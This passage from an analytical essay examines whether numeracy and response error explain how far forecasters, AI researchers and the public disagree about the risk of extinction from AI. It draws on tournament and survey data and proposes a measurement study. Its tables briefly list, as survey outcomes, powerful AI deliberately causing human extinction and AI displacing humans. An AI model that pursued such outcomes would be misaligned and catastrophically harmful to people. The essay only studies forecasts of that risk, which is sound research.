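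The two camps' answers to other questions make it even less likely that they differ in number skills. Both expected AI to outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the worried and 90% for the sceptics. A group that pulled all its answers toward 50% would be unlikely to give a median as high as 88%. The participants also divided 100% among a set of outcomes by 2100, and the table shows the medians for some of the unlikely ones.

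| Outcome by 2100 | Worried | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| People intentionally use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI, or people using it, halves the population without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because people use AI to do harm | 2% | 4% |
| Very low well-being, mainly through AI that nobody directed to cause it | 1% | 2.5% |

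The worried group's probability for extinction intended by AI was about 800 times the sceptics' (before rounding), but its probability for extinction intended by humans was only about 18 times theirs. The worried group gave lower probabilities than the sceptics for a miserable future in which most people survive. People who inflated every small probability would have given higher numbers for all of these outcomes. The reversal is partly mechanical, because probability assigned to extinction can't also be assigned to other outcomes. Even so, the worried group's answers look like those of people with specific expectations about what AI will do.

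Over 1,000 years the two groups nearly agreed, giving medians of 40% and 30% for at least one of a set of very bad outcomes from AI. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked by what year AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Much of the disagreement about 2100 is therefore about timing. Changing the response scale would not reconcile the groups' starting points. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from cases in which a more intelligent species drove others extinct.

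One finding from the XPT points the other way. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that forecasters who gave high probabilities for one danger tended to give high probabilities for others. He suggests that they may disagree about how fragile the world is. But the same pattern would appear if some people habitually overstated small probabilities of every kind. Asking the same forecasters about deaths from lightning and bee stings would help to separate the two explanations, since a person who thinks civilisation is fragile has no reason to overstate either.

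### Mistakes that the forecasters reported

The participants explained most changes to their forecasts, and several of the explanations describe response error in people with a great deal of practice.

One sceptic initially forecast 0.2%, then worked through questions that broke the risk into steps and got a result about a hundred times lower. This person admitted to "hedging up", partly because they disliked forecasting 0% and partly because the event was so far away. They revised their forecast to 0.1%, still about 50 times the calculated figure. Another sceptic had been debating how many zeros to put after the decimal point, and removed one "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

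A third participant wrote that the first forecast, one in ten million, was a typing error and should have been one in a million. The project's table gives that first forecast as 0.0000001%, which is one in a billion. Without the percent sign, 0.0000001 is one in ten million, so somebody probably treated a decimal as a percentage. A conversion error of a factor of 100 seems to have got past both people chosen for the quality of their forecasts and professional forecasting researchers.

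These slips greatly increase the variance of the forecasts but don't change the median of either camp. The logarithms of the 22 first forecasts, as printed, have a variance of about 5.1. Replacing the mistyped forecast with the intended value, one in a million, lowers the variance to 3.6, so a single typing error produced 29% of it. If the mistyped entry was actually one in ten million, correcting it removes about 10%. Also replacing the first forecast of the person who argued over zeros with their final one lowers the variance to 2.7, just over half the original.

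The difference between the two camps' averages accounts for 44% of the variance in the printed forecasts and 60% after these two changes. Most of the rest is disagreement among sceptics about whether the risk is nearer one in 100 or one in a million. Some of that disagreement is surely sincere, but a stray zero has the most effect at such low probabilities, and people have the least sense of what these numbers mean. Someone who looked only at the variance of logarithms could correctly conclude that response error was a major source of disagreement about AI, even though it contributed almost nothing to the gap between the two camps.

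The answers from the full tournament follow the same pattern. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Apart from two very low answers, the 29 AI experts' estimates ranged from roughly one in 1,000 to near certainty. The eightfold difference between the groups' medians is far smaller than the range within either group.

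Rosenberg and colleagues also checked whether people's forecasts were consistent. If someone gives an event a 10% chance, and catastrophe a 50% chance if it happens, their overall chance of catastrophe can't be below 5%. The researchers asked people who broke this rule to revise their answers. Of 647 sets of forecasts, 13 (2%) still had problems. Six were still inconsistent or never revised, and seven implied a probability of exactly 0% or 100% that the researchers took to be a mistake. In the AI Impacts survey, 7% of respondents gave impossible answers about the dates of milestones, although that was a different task and they had no chance to revise their answers. The 2% figure is good evidence that these forecasters can handle conditional probabilities, but it doesn't show whether their probabilities are too high or too low.

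### Experts who disagreed about bird flu

An earlier survey shows how one capable group can state a higher risk than another without getting any arithmetic wrong. In October 2005, before a meeting called by the epidemiologist Larry Brilliant, researchers asked public health experts and technology experts how likely the H5N1 bird flu virus was to begin spreading efficiently between people within three years. *Communicating Uncertainty*, an article by one of the researchers in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that most of the public health experts gave about 10%, with a minority higher, and that the technology experts gave higher numbers.

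The article calls the technology experts "as smart a lay audience as one could imagine" and suggests that they saw how worried the specialists were and assumed that the probability must be high. But the specialists also expected the virus to kill 15% of those it infected, and even a 10% chance of that is alarming. If this explanation is right, the technology experts reported their beliefs accurately but had formed them by misreading the specialists' concern. A member of the public who hears that leading scientists fear extinction from AI could easily make the same inference. The survey can't confirm this explanation, though, and some of the technology experts may instead have sided with the more worried specialists.

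In 2005 the outsiders gave higher numbers than the specialists, but in the XPT the superforecasters were the outsiders on AI and gave lower numbers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* likewise found that the AI experts least familiar with the main ideas of AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Lack of knowledge can evidently push answers either way, so we can't assume that the group with the higher numbers is the confused one.

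### Whether the lower forecasts were more accurate

If people who understand probability better give lower odds of catastrophe, the forecasters with the best records should be the least worried. In September 2025 the institute published results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by then.

Giving low probabilities did not make the superforecasters' AI forecasts more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to the outcomes that occurred.

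| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Result on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

An event given a 2.3% chance will sometimes happen, and that alone doesn't make the forecast bad, but four such surprises look worse. If the four questions were independent, the results would favour the experts' forecasts by a factor of about 65. But anyone who underestimated AI progress in general would have missed on all four, so the real evidence is much weaker. It still counts against the idea that the lower number is the more skilful forecast.

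Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. If poor forecasting skill explained why some of them gave high odds of extinction, the least accurate should have been the most worried.

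That counts against a large role for skill among forecasters, though not decisively. The forecasters were all fairly good, which makes any link harder to find, and the questions rarely tested whether they could tell a probability of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many of the unlikely events in the questions did not happen.

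The educated members of the public who answered the same questions scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical one at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Among them, those who were more accurate on the near-term questions tended to state lower risks of extinction. This is probably the closest thing to direct evidence that some of the public's high numbers come from weak forecasting skills. But careless answers could produce the same pattern, and people who follow the news might have done better on the near-term questions for reasons unrelated to their skill with probability.

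### How large the share is likely to be

No single figure applies to everyone. The estimates below are judgments based mostly on evidence from health surveys or from tasks unrelated to AI.

For the general public, numeracy probably accounts for between 5% and 20% of the variance in the logarithm of stated risk. The lower end assumes that the link is weaker than in the breast cancer study, and the upper end allows for the imprecision of the tests. Response error as a whole probably accounts for much more, perhaps over half. People whose answers shift by a factor of several hundred thousand when the question changes can't have held their first answer firmly. But most of their answers may have shifted by a similar factor, in which case the differences between people would be more meaningful than the numbers themselves.

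Numeracy probably explains less than 5% of the disagreement among AI researchers, because it explained little in the Dutch samples and the engineers had similar scores. Other response errors matter more. The researchers' answers clustered at round numbers, changed with the wording, and may include many fifties from people with no view. A reasonable guess is that all response errors together explain between a tenth and a third of the disagreement. The gap between a researcher who says 1% and one who says 5% could easily come from rounding. The gap between 1% and 50% is more likely to reflect different beliefs, unless the second researcher said "fifty" because they had no answer.

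Practised forecasters who say 25% and those who say 0.1% almost certainly disagree about the world. They had argued for weeks, and their answers differed far more on some outcomes than on others. But for forecasts below about 0.01%, it would be unwise to treat a difference such as one in 100,000 versus one in ten million as a disagreement without asking the forecasters.

The eightfold gap between the XPT's experts and superforecasters is the hardest case because it is small enough that a modest difference in how the two groups use numbers could produce it. With an anchor of 50% and a g of about 0.62, which is within the range Enke and Graeber observed, compression would turn the superforecasters' 0.38% into the experts' 3%. For this to explain the gap, the experts would have to compress a good deal and the superforecasters hardly at all. The accuracy results show no such difference, though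 they would not have detected one confined to small probabilities. Differences in belief probably explain most of the gap, but nobody has ruled out a difference in how the groups use numbers.

### A study that would measure it

A decisive study would have to measure each person's habits with numbers separately from their beliefs about AI. Researchers could recruit members of the public, AI researchers and experienced forecasters, and first give all three groups a numeracy test that includes the Berlin questions and new items on chances below one in 1,000. Asking people to rate their own numeracy would not be enough. In one study that Ghazal and colleagues cite, 70% of participants called themselves good with numbers, but only 2% of those answered three test questions correctly.

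Participants would then state the chances of about 20 events with known rates, from one in a million to well above half, mixed with questions about AI. Someone who gives ten times the true rate for lightning, floods and plane crashes probably overstates small chances in general. The researchers could estimate each person's typical error on the events with known rates and check how much of the disagreement about AI it predicts. Some errors would come from not knowing the true rates, so half of the participants could first read the rates in a different format and then convert them.

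Asking everyone again a few weeks later would measure random error. If the correlation between a person's two answers about AI were 0.8, about 20% of the variance would be noise or changes of mind. The remaining 80% would still include stable habits as well as belief. Separating these requires a measure of belief that doesn't ask people to state a number, such as asking whether extinction from AI is more or less likely than drawing the one red ball from a large urn. The number of balls at which a person's answer switches gives a second estimate, c, of the logarithm of their belief. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated to each other and to the belief itself, the covariance of s and c equals Var(b), which gives belief's share of the variance. In practice this would be an upper limit on that share, because the errors will be somewhat related: someone with no feel for one in a million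 will also have trouble imagining a million balls.

Researchers would also need to randomly assign participants to answer in percentages or as one in X, with or without rare events for comparison, and ask anyone who answers 50% to explain why. They could then use a short quiz on AI, a reasoning test and a question about worry to check whether numeracy predicts the answers after accounting for those results.

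Even then, a correlation with numeracy could reflect something the researchers hadn't measured, so the study should include an experiment. Half of each sample could answer using a display that converts their number into other forms as they type, so that 2% also appears as "1 in 50" and as a number of expected deaths. If this reduced both the spread within each sample and the gap between the worried and the unworried, response error would be a cause of the disagreement. If people corrected misplaced decimal points but the gap stayed, the gap would have to have another cause. The display might itself frighten people into giving lower numbers or reassure them into giving higher ones, so it should also be tried on the events with known rates.

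The number of participants needed would depend on how small an effect the researchers wanted to find. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.3, they would need about 85 people, but for −0.1, which would explain 1% of the variance, they would need about 780. There aren't 780 people with long records of accurate forecasting who would be willing to take a numeracy test, so for forecasters the study could only rule out a large effect. The larger study is feasible with AI researchers, since AI Impacts got answers from 2,778 of them in 2023, and answering the four Berlin questions as well would have taken each researcher about five minutes.
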